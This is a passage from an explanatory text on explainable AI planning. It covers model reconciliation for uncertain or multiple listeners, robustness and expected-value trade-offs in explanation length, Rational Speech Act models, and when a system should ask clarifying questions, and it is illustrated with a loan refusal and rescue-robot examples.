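In these studies the researchers had drawn the listener's map themselves, so they knew exactly what was wrong with it. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) drops the assumption that the system knows the listener's model. It describes the listener with an *annotated model*, which marks the conditions she may or may not believe as uncertain. If there are k uncertain conditions, there are 2^k possible listeners, so four conditions give 16 listeners and ten give 1,024.

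Each uncertain condition has a probability p that the listener believes it. To get the probability of one particular listener, the system multiplies together p for every uncertain condition she believes and 1 − p for every one she doesn't. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the listeners for whom it works:

robustness = sum of the probabilities of all possible listeners for whom the decision is best after the corrections

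A *conformant explanation* has a robustness of 1, meaning it works for every listener in the set. In the loan example, stating only the 40% rule (R) helps the applicant who already knows her total, so its robustness is 0.3. Stating only the 46% total (F) has a robustness of 0.5, and stating both raises it to 1.

The lender's table doesn't quite fit an annotated model, because the formula treats the conditions as independent. An applicant knows R with probability 0.5 and F with probability 0.3, so the formula would give a probability of 0.15 that an applicant knows both, which the lender has ruled out. Including such an applicant does no harm here, because she already understands the refusal. In other problems, accounting for an impossible listener could lead the system to include a statement that nobody needs.

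### Checking the two extremes

Testing an explanation on 1,024 listeners would mean finding the best plan in 1,024 models, but Sreedharan and colleagues found that two models are enough. The *most permissive model* makes the goal as easy to reach as any possible listener could believe. In this model, actions have all their possible helpful effects and none of their merely possible requirements or harmful effects, every uncertain fact about the starting situation is true, and the goal demands as little as possible. The *most restrictive model* makes the opposite assumptions.

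Suppose a robot is explaining its route to a listener who may think any of several corridors is open or blocked. The most permissive map has all of these corridors open, and the most restrictive has them all blocked. If the route is the shortest on the most permissive map, no listener can know of a shorter one, because blocking a corridor never creates a shortcut. She might still think the route itself is blocked, but if the robot can follow it on the most restrictive map, it can follow it on every map in between. A route that passes both tests is therefore the shortest one for every possible listener.

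The robot's plan usually fails at least one of these tests at first, so the program searches for corrections that make it pass. It starts with none and tries larger and larger sets, applying each to both models, until the plan is optimal in the most permissive model and executable in the most restrictive one. Each statement about an uncertain condition brings the two models closer together, because everyone who hears it then believes the same thing about that condition. A solution always exists, since in the worst case the program can correct every difference.

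The program can quickly check that the plan is executable by following it step by step, but checking that it is optimal takes much longer because the program must show that no better plan exists.

### A rescue robot with 16 possible commanders

In the researchers' main example, a robot explores a building after a disaster while a human commander directs it from outside. It is at point P1 and has to collect data at P5. Her picture of the situation may differ from the robot's in four ways: whether the path from P1 to P9 is open, whether the path from P4 to P5 is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. That makes 16 possible commanders. The program found three statements that together work for all of them:

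- The robot can't use its hands.
- It would need its hands to clear rubble.
- The path from P1 to P9 isn't clear.

A commander who thinks the path to P9 is open might expect the robot to take it. If she learns only that it is blocked, she might expect the robot to clear it, so she also has to hear about the hands. The program doesn't need to mention the path from P4 to P5, because after these three statements the plan is the best whatever she thinks about that path.

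The actual commander already knew that the robot needs hands to clear rubble, so she didn't need to be told. The program told her anyway because another possible commander might have thought the robot could clear rubble without hands.

The published example contains a slip. It describes the commander as wrongly believing that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, but then she wouldn't need to be told that the path isn't clear. The explanation makes sense if she wrongly believes that the path is open, as she does in a later example in the same paper.

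### Time and superfluous statements

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with computing a separate explanation for each possible listener. The table gives the times in seconds:

| Possible listeners | Separate explanations | One explanation for all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

With 16 listeners, the single explanation took less than a third of the time that separate explanations did. Separate explanations also wouldn't solve the problem, because one that works for one listener may fail for another. For example, saying that a corridor is open could show one listener that the robot's route is possible but lead another to expect a shortcut.

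Nearly five minutes is still a long wait for an answer, especially with only four uncertain conditions. The program only has to check two models, but each new condition gives it more combinations of corrections to try. The last doubling of the set multiplied the time by about 2.5. If that continued, ten uncertain conditions would take most of a day, though faster computers and planning programs would shorten this.

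The 2021 paper reports a larger test with 30 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and exploring with a rover. The researchers created each listener by deleting five random conditions from the program's model, then marked three conditions as uncertain, which gave eight possible listeners. The program took between 2 seconds and 29 minutes per problem.

Its explanations contained 112 statements, and 51 of them (46%) concerned uncertain conditions. Sreedharan and colleagues count all 51 as superfluous, though some might have been new to real listeners. In the loan example, both facts are uncertain, and four in five applicants already know one of them, so on average 40% of what the letter tells an applicant would be something she already knows.

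An explanation that has to suit hundreds of possible listeners could become so long that the real listener misses the statement meant for her. This is hardly a problem for a two-sentence letter.

The system can avoid some of the repetition by penalizing statements about conditions the listener may already know about, so that it prefers statements that are certain to be new to her. Sometimes no explanation can be made from those statements alone. The system could then use a conditional explanation, which asks her what she believes before explaining the decision.

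The researchers tested conformant explanations only on computer-generated listeners. They left these explanations out of the studies with people, reasoning that they have the same properties as ordinary minimal ones and differ only in how the system estimates the listener's model. But ordinary minimal explanations contain nothing the listener already knows, while conformant ones may contain a lot, so the studies can't show how people react to being told things they already know.

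### Several listeners at once

The same program can write one explanation for several people whose beliefs are known. It treats whatever they all believe as certain and whatever only some of them believe as uncertain.

In a second rescue example, the robot needs tools from a teammate inside the building before it can collect the data at P5. The teammate is at P10, and the robot plans to meet him at P4. Both the teammate and the commander outside wrongly think the path from P1 to P9 is clear and the path from P2 to P3 is closed. The commander therefore expects the robot to fetch the tools from P10, and the teammate expects to hand them over at P9. The teammate also wrongly thinks the path from P4 to P5 is blocked, so he expects the robot to take a long detour afterwards.

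The program's explanation corrects all three mistakes. It includes the fact that the path from P4 to P5 is open, which the commander already knows but the teammate definitely needs to hear. If there were only one listener and the program were unsure what that person believed, the same statement might turn out to be useless.

The robot could also talk to each person separately. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this might confuse a team whose members rely on a shared understanding of the situation. Refused loan applicants aren't a team, so a lender doesn't have that reason to send them all the same letter, but it might still do so because one letter with both facts is cheap and works for all of them.

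Combining several people's beliefs can also create listeners who don't exist. Suppose two corridors are blocked, but one teammate thinks only the first is open and the other thinks only the second is. On the most permissive map, both corridors are open. If a shortcut runs through both, the program has to rule it out, even though neither teammate would expect the robot to take it.

### An applicant outside the set

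A robustness of 1 guarantees that an explanation works for everyone in the set, but the real listener may not be in it. Suppose an applicant knows about the 40% rule and knows that lenders count co-signed loans, but thinks they count only half of each loan. Her own debts are 31% of her income and the co-signed loan adds 15%, so she calculates 31 + 7.5 = 38.5%. If the lender writes that it refuses anyone above 40% and that her co-signed loan counts, she will agree with both statements and still expect approval.

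The lender could have prevented this by writing that the loan counts in full, or by giving the 46% figure. But all three applicants on its list would take "counts" to mean "counts in full", so the shorter wording already has a robustness of 1. A program that looks for the shortest explanation would leave out "in full" because nobody on the list needs it. The more the program shortens an explanation, the more likely it is to remove something that would have helped a listener who isn't on the list.

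If the lender added this applicant to its list with a probability of 0.1 and scaled down the other probabilities, the robustness of the short wording would drop to 0.9. The program would then restore "in full" to bring the robustness back to 1. The method can handle a misconception only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

A system could try to account for every possible listener by including every model that its facts and actions could describe. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) consider such a set and think it is unlikely to produce concise explanations. It would also leave out some listeners. If the lender's program records only whether an applicant knows that her co-signed loan counts, it cannot describe someone who thinks only half of it counts.

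The 2018 method requires a set of possible listeners that the system has already learned, which is difficult to get. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests learning from other people instead, using an approach from *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019). The system shows people different messages about the problem and learns which ones make the steps of a plan understandable. It then looks for the least demanding combination of messages that should make the whole plan understandable to a new listener. The system doesn't have to list anyone's beliefs, but it assumes that the new listener thinks like the people who took part. A lender that tested its letters only on people who had never co-signed a loan would learn nothing about the applicant who halves her co-signed loan.

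More recent projects have looked for other ways around the problem:

- *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers it unrealistic to expect people to describe everything they believe to a robot that assists them. Its system has a language model predict the mismatch from the user's question.
- In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), the person and the robot correct each other in conversation, because neither is likely to start with a complete picture.
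- *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports that one worker leaves for the next. It doesn't model the reader at all, because the next worker may not have been chosen yet and can't answer questions before the report is due.

An applicant's reply could reveal that she isn't in the set of listeners the lender considers possible. If she writes back that she calculates 38.5%, the lender can work out how she got that number. A conformant explanation doesn't depend on such a reply, but it also can't benefit from one that arrives after the letter has gone out.

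### Listeners who think in less detail

Some listeners have no false beliefs but think about a problem in less detail than the system does. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that can sample rock only when its battery is above 75%. The rover plans to return to its lander and recharge first. An operator who hasn't thought about batteries asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock.

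The details she is missing could include three battery thresholds and whether the rover's storage is full. The program has no record of which ones she is missing, so it considers many versions of its own model, each with different details left out. Her question narrows them down, because she wouldn't suggest going straight to the rock if she knew of a requirement that made it impossible. The program keeps the versions in which her suggestion would work and tailors its explanation to those that leave out the most.

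An explanation that rules out her suggestion for someone who knows very little also rules it out for anyone who knows more, because learning about more requirements can't make an impossible plan possible. The program needs to tell her that sampling rock takes a battery above 75%, but it can leave out the lower thresholds and the storage.

The researchers tested this on five standard planning problems, with 30 versions of each, hiding half of the kinds of detail from a simulated listener. When the listener suggested one alternative plan, restoring a single kind of detail was always enough to rule it out. In the rover problems, this took 3.6 corrections on average, compared with 169 to explain everything. When the listener suggested four alternatives, about 11 corrections were needed. Finding the shortest explanation in that case took over three minutes, but a faster method took about 50 seconds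 and found explanations only 5% longer.

They also demonstrated the method on a robot that puts away groceries and needs a person's help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A novice asks why it can't finish the job alone, and learns that it can't reach the shelf. An expert suggests gripping the jar low, and learns that this would make the robot's arm hit the table.

This method assumes that the listener's beliefs are incomplete but not false. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* considers what happens when they may be false. The program can still show that the listener's alternative is impossible, but she may also think that the system's own plan is impossible. The book suggests letting her ask about each step she doubts. The applicant who counts only half of her co-signed loan has this problem, because she considers the right detail but gets it wrong.

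### Listeners who lack the system's vocabulary

Corrections help only if the listener understands the terms in them. Many AI systems learn from data and represent situations as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a user. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user supplies the vocabulary. The paper's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to reach a key and the program plans to jump over a skull on the way. The user lists concepts she finds relevant, such as being on a ladder or having a skull on the left, and gives examples of situations with and without each one. The program trains a classifier on these examples to recognise each concept.

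Suppose she asks why the player jumps instead of walking left. The program starts with all the concepts on her list that are missing from the situation where walking left fails, since any of them might be a requirement. It then samples situations where walking left works. If a concept is missing from one of these too, it can't be a requirement, and the program crosses it off. "No skull on the left" remains, so the program tells her that the player can walk left only when there is no skull there.

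She might suggest attacking the skull instead, but the program estimates from samples that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while its whole plan costs 20.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the program also estimates how likely each explanation is to be true and gives only those above a set confidence level.

If the program crosses off every concept, the user's list is incomplete. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests showing her a situation where the action fails and one where it works, then asking what is missing from the first but present in the second. This helps if she knows the right concept and just forgot to list it.

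The refused applicant may not know the concept that the explanation needs. Suppose she offers only the concept "my own debts are below 40% of my income". This is true of her, so it can't be the requirement she fails to meet. The lender shows her an approved application, and she notices that the other person hasn't co-signed a loan. But the lender has also approved people who co-signed small loans, so the program rules that out too. It needs a concept like "total debts, including other people's loans that I have promised to repay", and she may never have thought of her debts that way. Somebody would have to teach it to her, and Sreedharan and colleagues know of no general method for a system to do that.

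## How should an explanation change when some listeners are likelier than others?

After the loan applicant writes that her debts are only 31% of her income, the lender's system estimates a 0.845 probability that she knows the 40% rule and lacks only the 46% total. It could still send her both facts, a conformant explanation that works whatever the probabilities are, or it could send only the 46% total, at some risk of leaving her as puzzled as before.

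### What one more sentence is worth

To choose between the two letters, the lender has to put a value on understanding and a price on words. Suppose it is worth 10 if the applicant understands the refusal, and each statement costs 2 in time and attention. The expected value then depends on the letter's robustness, or the chance that it works:

expected value = 10 × robustness − 2 × number of statements

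| What the letter states | Before her message | After her message |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 10 × 1 − 4 = 6 | 10 × 1 − 4 = 6 |
| Only the 46% total (F) | 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 | 10 × 0.845 − 2 = 6.45 |
| Only the 40% rule (R) | 10 × 0.3 − 2 = 1 | 10 × 0.042 − 2 = −1.58 |

The letter with both facts scores highest at first, but after her message the letter with F alone scores slightly higher. Once the letter contains F, adding the rule, R, helps only an applicant who doesn't know it. The probability of that is now 0.155, so R adds 10 × 0.155 = 1.55 to the expected value. The system should include R if the penalty for each statement is less than 1.55 and leave it out if the penalty is more.

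A penalty of 2 per sentence is high for a letter, since five sentences would cancel out the whole benefit of understanding. A more realistic penalty might be 0.1, and then the system should state the rule unless it is at least 99% sure that she knows it. Higher penalties make more sense for a spoken warning or for the thirtieth detail of a robot's plan.

The calculation also assumes that a failed explanation does no harm beyond the wasted words. But an applicant who still thinks the lender made a mistake might pay to apply again and get the same answer. If the harm from each failure exceeds about 2.9, giving both facts is again the better choice, even at a price of 2.

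The probability of 0.845 depends on invented figures, including a 0.2 chance that an applicant who knows neither fact would write the message. If the real chance is 0.4, the probability falls to 0.76, F alone scores 5.6, and leaving out the rule is a mistake.

Overconfidence always pushes the system towards saying less. Suppose that each statement lowers the score by 1, and the system puts the probability that she lacks only F at 95%, when it should be 84.5%. It calculates an expected score of 8.5 for F alone and 8 for F and the rule together, so it leaves out the rule. The correct expected score for F alone is 7.45, and the letter fails about three times as often as the system predicts.

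### Beliefs with weights

In the loan example, an applicant either knows a fact or doesn't. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) extends model reconciliation to beliefs of different strengths by giving each of the listener's beliefs a weight. A combination of facts gets a score of e (about 2.718) raised to the total weight of the beliefs it fits, and its probability is that score divided by the sum of all the combinations' scores. An explanation should raise the probability of the decision under the listener's model.

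Their examples use only letters, but one of them fits the applicant who thinks her brother's promise to pay settles the matter. She believes he makes the payments, and that if he does, the loan isn't her debt. Each belief has a weight of 2. Nothing she believes connects the loan to the refusal, so the refusal starts with a probability of 0.5.

| What the system tells her | Probability of the refusal | Explanatory gain | Probability of the statements | Explanatory power |
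|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan counts as her debt | 0.50 | none | 0.19 | none |
| If it counts, the lender refuses her | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

*Explanatory gain* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the refusal's new probability to its old one. It measures how well the statements would explain the refusal if she accepted them. *Explanatory power* adds a share, here half, of the statements' prior probability in her model. An explanation that conflicts with what she probably believes therefore has less explanatory power than one with the same gain that doesn't.

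That penalty is small. Both statements together still score highest by a wide margin, although her model gives them a probability of only 0.09. Vasileiou and colleagues recognise that such an explanation may not lead anyone to accept the decision, so they also let the system name a belief that the listener should drop. If she drops the belief that her brother's payments make the loan his alone, the probability of the two statements rises from 0.09 to 0.5. This adds 2.47 to the gain, and explanatory power rises to 3.96.

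The revised score can, oddly, favour explanations that contradict the listener, because it gives credit for overcoming a conflict. Another explanation that made the refusal just as certain and already had a probability of 0.9 in her model would score only 1.45. The calculation also assumes that she drops the belief when the system tells her to.

The probabilities can also describe either how sure the applicant is or how sure the system is about what she believes. Vasileiou and colleagues mention both meanings and use one set of numbers for them. But an applicant who is half sure that the loan counts may need only brief confirmation, whereas if the system is half sure that she believes it counts, she may be certain that it doesn't.

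Finding the explanation with the most power would take too long, so the program instead finds one whose probability is above a guaranteed minimum. It takes up to 200 of the most probable combinations of facts in which the decision holds and looks for an explanation among the statements that are true in all of them. If those statements aren't enough, it tries again with fewer combinations.

The researchers tested this on planning, scheduling and random logic problems, with no human participants. They gave the beliefs random weights and created listeners by deleting or altering parts of the program's own knowledge. Within a limit of 500 seconds, the program solved 24 to 28 of about 37 planning problems, depending on how much the listener was missing, while a version without probabilities solved 22 to 25. On about 32 random problems, the new program solved only 20 or 21, while the version without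 probabilities solved 23 to 29. These tests measure speed, and nobody has checked whether people find explanations with more explanatory power better.

### Choosing words by simulating the listener

Cognitive scientists have a similar theory of how people choose their words, the *Rational Speech Act* framework, in which a speaker picks a message by simulating how it would change a listener's beliefs. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discusses an example with three apples, any number of which may be red. The speaker can say that none, some or all of them are red.

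The calculation starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who only rules out what the message makes false. If every number of red apples was equally likely beforehand, this listener hears "some" and gives one, two and three a probability of 1/3 each. "All" leaves only three. A speaker who sees three red apples therefore prefers "all", and in the simplest version of the model she says it three times out of four. A *pragmatic listener* takes "some" to suggest "not all" because he reasons that a speaker who saw three would probably have said "all". He therefore lowers the probability of three from 1/3 to 1/9.

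Harding and colleagues apply the framework to explanations by replacing information with usefulness. Their speaker works out what the listener would do after each message and how well that would turn out for him. She then chooses each message with a probability proportional to

e^(β × (usefulness − cost))

where β is how strongly she favours the best option. With the loan figures after the applicant's message, a speaker with a β of 1 would state F alone 61% of the time and both facts 39% of the time. With a β of 10, she would state F alone 99% of the time. A small β helps to describe people, who don't always pick the best message, while a lender's program could simply take the highest score.

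The speaker may not know what the listener wants the explanation for. Harding and colleagues let the speaker list the decisions the listener might face, weight each by its probability, and add up how much a message would help with each. The lender could do this for an applicant who may want either to contest the refusal or to apply again. Harding and colleagues also measure an explanation by how much better the listener would do with it than without it. This value can be negative, which means the speaker should not give the explanation.

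*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that someone with no prior information about how an AI's predictions relate to the truth can't use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is right. She would have to be told directly, for instance by being given the probability that the prediction is correct.

All of this assumes that the speaker simulates the right listener. Wang and colleagues prove that small differences between the two sides' assumptions cause only small changes in the best way to communicate. But how much these differences matter depends on a setting much like β, which controls how firmly the speaker commits to the best message. Firm commitment improves communication when both sides share the same assumptions, but it magnifies the mismatch when they don't. In the extreme case, the two sides may match messages to meanings in entirely different ways. Wang and colleagues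 also found in simulations that planning with only one round of reasoning about the other side, as many such models do, worked less well under mismatches than reasoning back and forth until the answer settled.

### Why are we going this way?

In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a model of this kind against explanations that people chose. In their scenarios, Alice is taking her friend Bob to buy a snack in a town with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. The main street may be closed for a parade, one shop may be closed, the bank workers may be on strike, and Alice may need cash. At some point Bob asks why they are going this way.

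Bob may know about any combination of these circumstances, or wrongly believe in some, which makes 16 possible Bobs. The model starts with a prior that he probably expects nothing unusual. It then updates this prior on his question and on the earlier turns he didn't ask about. Alice can say something true about each circumstance or leave it out. The model scores each explanation by how much sense her route would make to Bob, now and later in the walk, averaged over the possible Bobs. It then subtracts a penalty for length and a "social cost" for telling him things he already knows.

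The researchers recruited 100 people, excluded five who had failed most of the comprehension checks, and had each participant choose Alice's explanation in 9 of 15 scenarios by ticking any of four statements. The table shows how much of the variation in how often people ticked each statement the different models accounted for:

| Model | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Full model | 88% |
| Alice assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 86% |
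| Alice ignores what may confuse Bob later | 81% |
| No social cost | 51% |
| No social cost, but an extra layer of reasoning about the listener | 73% |

The social cost mattered most. Without it, the model kept adding remarks such as "Main Street is open", which participants rarely chose. Participants also anticipated later questions. In one scenario, Alice goes to the cash machine because she needs cash and the bank is closed. Participants had her mention the parade too, because Bob would otherwise wonder on the way back why she was avoiding the main street.

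Working out what Bob knew added only two percentage points. It helped in some cases, such as when Bob had already followed Alice past a turn that made sense only if one shop was closed, and hadn't asked about it. People then tended to explain something else. But for most of these explanations, it was enough to assume that Bob, like most people, expected an ordinary day. The researchers also fitted each model to the same answers they tested it on, which makes all the percentages somewhat too high.

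The study measured what people chose to say but did not test whether a real Bob would have understood. The social cost likewise reflects explainers' reluctance to state the obvious, which may be stronger than listeners' annoyance at hearing it. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) extends the framework to other feelings, with participants playing a doctor explaining something to a patient. An explanation that traces a bad outcome to the listener's own actions can cause guilt or regret, as it might for an applicant who co-signed a loan to help her brother.

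Chandra and colleagues have also used the approach to explain surprising results in the programming language JavaScript, where adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text. Their tool searches for a faulty version of the language in which the program would give a different result, treats the fault as the user's probable misconception, and corrects it. For the empty lists, it explains that the plus sign turns anything that isn't a number into text and joins the pieces together.

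### Directions to a hidden treasure

Researchers can also score an explanation by what a listener manages to do with it. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) had 50 people write directions to a treasure on 24 maps for a partner who could see only the squares around her. The participants wrote 1,200 explanations, which averaged 21 words.

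To score the explanations, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, translate each one into guidance for a simulated traveller with the same limited view. The traveller could ask for a new translation if it got stuck. An explanation scored well if the traveller usually reached the treasure, took a short route and seldom had to ask again. For each map, the researchers then picked one explanation that the model ranked as good, one as medium and one as bad.

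The ranking predicted both how people rated the explanations and how well they searched with them. Another 50 participants rated good explanations above medium ones and medium ones above bad ones. Length did little to predict these ratings once the researchers accounted for the simulation's score, so participants weren't simply rewarding brevity. A third group of 50 searched for the treasure without help, and 150 more searched with an explanation. Having an explanation shortened the route by about 8 steps on average, and each higher level of quality saved nearly 4 more, though the gains varied from map to map.

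The writers also seem to have weighed the effort of writing more against the consequences of a mistake. They didn't write more when the treasure was further away (a correlation of 0.08), but they wrote much more on maps with many corridors and dead ends (0.73), where a wrong turn is hard to recover from. On open maps, "top-left corner" may be enough, because a traveller who strays can easily get back on course.

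The simulated traveller was sometimes a poor substitute for people. It failed with 15 explanations that participants rated highly and did well with 19 that they did not rate highly. Those 15 were twice as long and often counted out steps, and a single misaligned step could send the traveller badly off course. A lender that tested its letters only on a simulated applicant might therefore reject some that real applicants prefer.

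The study supports judging an explanation by simulating what a listener will do with it. It doesn't support adapting the explanation to different listeners, because all the travellers were missing the same information, a view of the map, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated listener has fixed abilities and knowledge.

### When words cost time

The best evidence that leaving things out can help comes from a task with spoken warnings, where each word delays the next. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch a grid of 24 changing numbers for four drones and click on any that became critical, while a voice assistant warned them about problems. Before each 17-second round, a briefing told them about either most of the coming problems or only a few.

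For some participants, the assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, until its speaking time ran out. For the others, the assistant used a Rational Speech Act planner that kept track of what the briefing had covered. If the listener already expected drone 3's battery to fail, the assistant said only "battery low" and used the saved time to report other problems.

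People understood the short alerts well. Their first click after a short alert was right 93% of the time, compared with 29% for someone going by the words alone. By the end of the round, they had found the problem after 95% of short alerts and 98% of full ones. Participants with the planner caught 86% of all problems, compared with 79% for those with the full alerts, and didn't report finding the task more demanding.

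The planner helped listeners more when they knew less, the opposite of what earlier simulations had predicted. After a briefing that covered few problems, it raised detection from 75% to 86%. After a fuller briefing, the difference was only 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. Much of the benefit probably came from the time the planner saved, which let it announce 83% of the problems that arose late in a round. The other assistant had run out of time by then and announced none of them.

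Das and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of shorter alerts from that of choosing and timing them better. They also wrote the briefings themselves, so they could give the planner an accurate picture of the listener. The lender can't be sure its picture of an applicant is accurate. An applicant who reads only about her co-signed loan may guess that the lender expects her to know the limit, but unlike a briefed participant, she can't work out what it is.

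### Three rules for choosing

Maximising expected value is only one way to use the probabilities. A cautious system could pick the explanation with the *best worst case*, which means comparing how each explanation would do with the listener it suits least. Or it could set a *robustness threshold* and send the shortest explanation that reaches it. With a price of 2 per statement, the rules give these results:

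| Rule | Before her message | After her message |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Both facts | F alone |
| Best worst case | Both facts | Both facts |
| Robustness of at least 0.8 | Both facts | F alone |
| Robustness of at least 0.9 | Both facts | Both facts |

Choosing an explanation by its expected value makes most sense when the explanation must be short, the probabilities are reliable and a failure is easy to repair. The drone alerts meet the first two conditions. The method would also suit a chat window where the applicant can immediately ask what the limit is, as long as she realises she needs to ask.

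The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, so an overconfident estimate can't distort its result. It suits cases where a failure would be serious or irreversible and the list of possible listeners is short enough to keep the explanation readable. The rule can also favor saying nothing. If each statement lowered the score by 6, stating both facts would score −2 for every applicant, and stating either fact alone would score −6 for at least one. Saying nothing would score 0 and be chosen, although stating F alone has an expected value of 2.45 after her message.

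A threshold is easier to set and check than a penalty for length. A lender could decide that its letters must work for at least 95% of applicants, then test them on a sample. In the loan example, a threshold of 0.8 agrees with expected value because the penalty for each statement is a fifth of the value of understanding, so a lender that chooses this threshold implicitly sets that penalty. The two rules give different results when the last few listeners need a lot of explaining. If going from 94% to 95% takes ten more sentences, a lender using the threshold must add them all, while one maximizing expected value would stop. A threshold also relies on accurate probabilities, unless the lender tests its letters on real applicants.

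### Who pays for the average

The main objection to expected value is that it sacrifices unusual listeners. Suppose a thousand applicants all write that their debts are only 31% of their income, and the system's estimate is exactly right. Leaving out the rule spares 845 of them a sentence they didn't need, a gain of 2 each. The other 155 don't understand the refusal, and each is worse off by 8. The gains total 1,690 and the losses 1,240, so the average improves even though nobody saves more than a few seconds.

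If every applicant runs the same risk, one could defend this gamble by saying that each might accept it beforehand, since she is more likely to gain than to lose. But the applicants who don't know the rule may be mostly people who are new to the country or have never borrowed before, and they would lose every time. They may also be the least likely to write back and ask.

The lender could give more weight to failures, or set the threshold separately for each group it can identify. For a short letter, it would be simpler to include every fact and use the probabilities to order them. The first sentence would give the co-signed loan and the 46% total, and the second would state the 40% rule. The 845 applicants who already know the rule could stop after the first sentence, and the other 155 would find it in the second.

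## When should a system ask before it explains?

The letter that states both the 40% rule and the 46% total repeats something most refused applicants already know. The lender's system could instead ask the applicant what she knows and then tell her only the rest. But she has to read and answer the question, so asking makes sense only if it saves her more effort than it adds.

### What a question costs

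The lender first estimated a probability of 0.5 that she knows only the rule (R), 0.3 that she knows only the total (F), and 0.2 that she knows neither. Each statement carries a penalty of 2. Let q be the penalty for each question, including her answer, and suppose for now that her answers are correct.

If the system asks nothing and states both facts, the cost is always 4.

If the system first asks each applicant whether she knows R, half say yes and need to hear only F, which adds 2 to the total. The other half hear both facts, which adds 4. The question itself adds q, so the average total is q + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) = 3 + q.

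The system could also ask every applicant who says no whether she knows F. Half of applicants get this second question, so questions add 1.5q on average. The 20% who know neither fact hear two statements and everyone else hears one, for an average total of 1.5q + (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.4 + 1.5q.

| Plan | Average cost | If q is 0.5 | If q is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State both facts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
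| Ask about R, then explain | 3 + q | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask about R, and about F if she says no | 2.4 + 1.5q | 3.15 | 4.65 |

Asking is worthwhile only while 2.4 + 1.5q is below 4, or q is below about 1.07. Asking only about R never gives the lowest total, because the second question saves more than the first. A question saves a statement only if the applicant already knows the fact. Applicants know R half the time, so the first question saves 1 on average. Those who don't know R know F with probability 0.6, so the second question saves 1.2 on average. Starting with F would raise the average total to 2.4 + 1.7q, because more applicants would say no and need a second question.

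A question is therefore worth asking only if it takes little more than half as much of the applicant's time as a statement would. Few questions are that quick, because typing an answer usually takes longer than reading a sentence. The lender shouldn't ask anything before sending a two-sentence letter, especially if the applicant's answer would take days to arrive. Asking makes more sense when it could save her from reading a page of background.

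Asking a question can also save the system from having to guess what the applicant knows. After she writes that her debts are only 31% of her income, stating F alone scores 6.45 and stating both facts scores 6. Asking whether she knows the rule, and adding it only if she doesn't, scores 7.69 − q. If q is 0.5, asking scores 7.19, which is higher than either alternative because the system can leave out the rule without leaving anyone puzzled.

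### Asking, or waiting for a correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds the same comparison into REVOIR, a method for assistants that receive ambiguous requests. REVOIR uses a language model to list what the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant could then do. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking and answering. Many other methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, but that can favour questions whose answers wouldn't affect what the assistant does. For example, the lender might be very unsure whether the applicant is angry, but finding out wouldn't help it choose which fact to state.

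In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit. Language models simulated all the users in these tests.

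The lender can also let the applicant correct it. In a chat, the system could state F and wait. Half of applicants would then understand, and the other half would have to ask what the limit is and then hear R. If their question adds q, the average cost is 2 + 0.5 × (q + 2) = 3 + 0.5q. This is lower than asking first when q is above 0.6, and lower than stating both facts when q is below 2.

This depends on the applicant writing back. When q is 1, waiting stops being the better choice if more than one in seven of the applicants who need the rule give up instead. REVOIR's users were correcting an assistant that had misunderstood what they wanted, and that kind of mistake is easier to notice than a missing fact.

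### Trees of questions and corrections

In their 2018 paper about the rescue robot and its commander, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed *conditional explanations* as well as conformant ones. A conditional explanation is a plan that specifies, for each stage of the conversation, either a question about one uncertain belief or a correction.

The program searches a tree of conversation plans made up of corrections and questions. When it chooses among corrections, it only has to follow the best one. A question has two possible answers, and the program needs a plan for both because it can't choose which one the listener gives. Each answer settles one uncertain belief, so the conversation can't loop. The conversation ends when the robot's plan is the best one under every set of beliefs consistent with the answers so far.

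In the paper's example, the robot asks the commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" She says yes, and the robot has nothing left to explain. If she had said no, it would have needed the full conformant explanation. An ordinary search adds up the costs of the two branches, so it would reject this question and give the full explanation straight away. The researchers therefore count the more expensive branch at a discount:

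cost of a question's branches = cheaper branch + γ × more expensive branch

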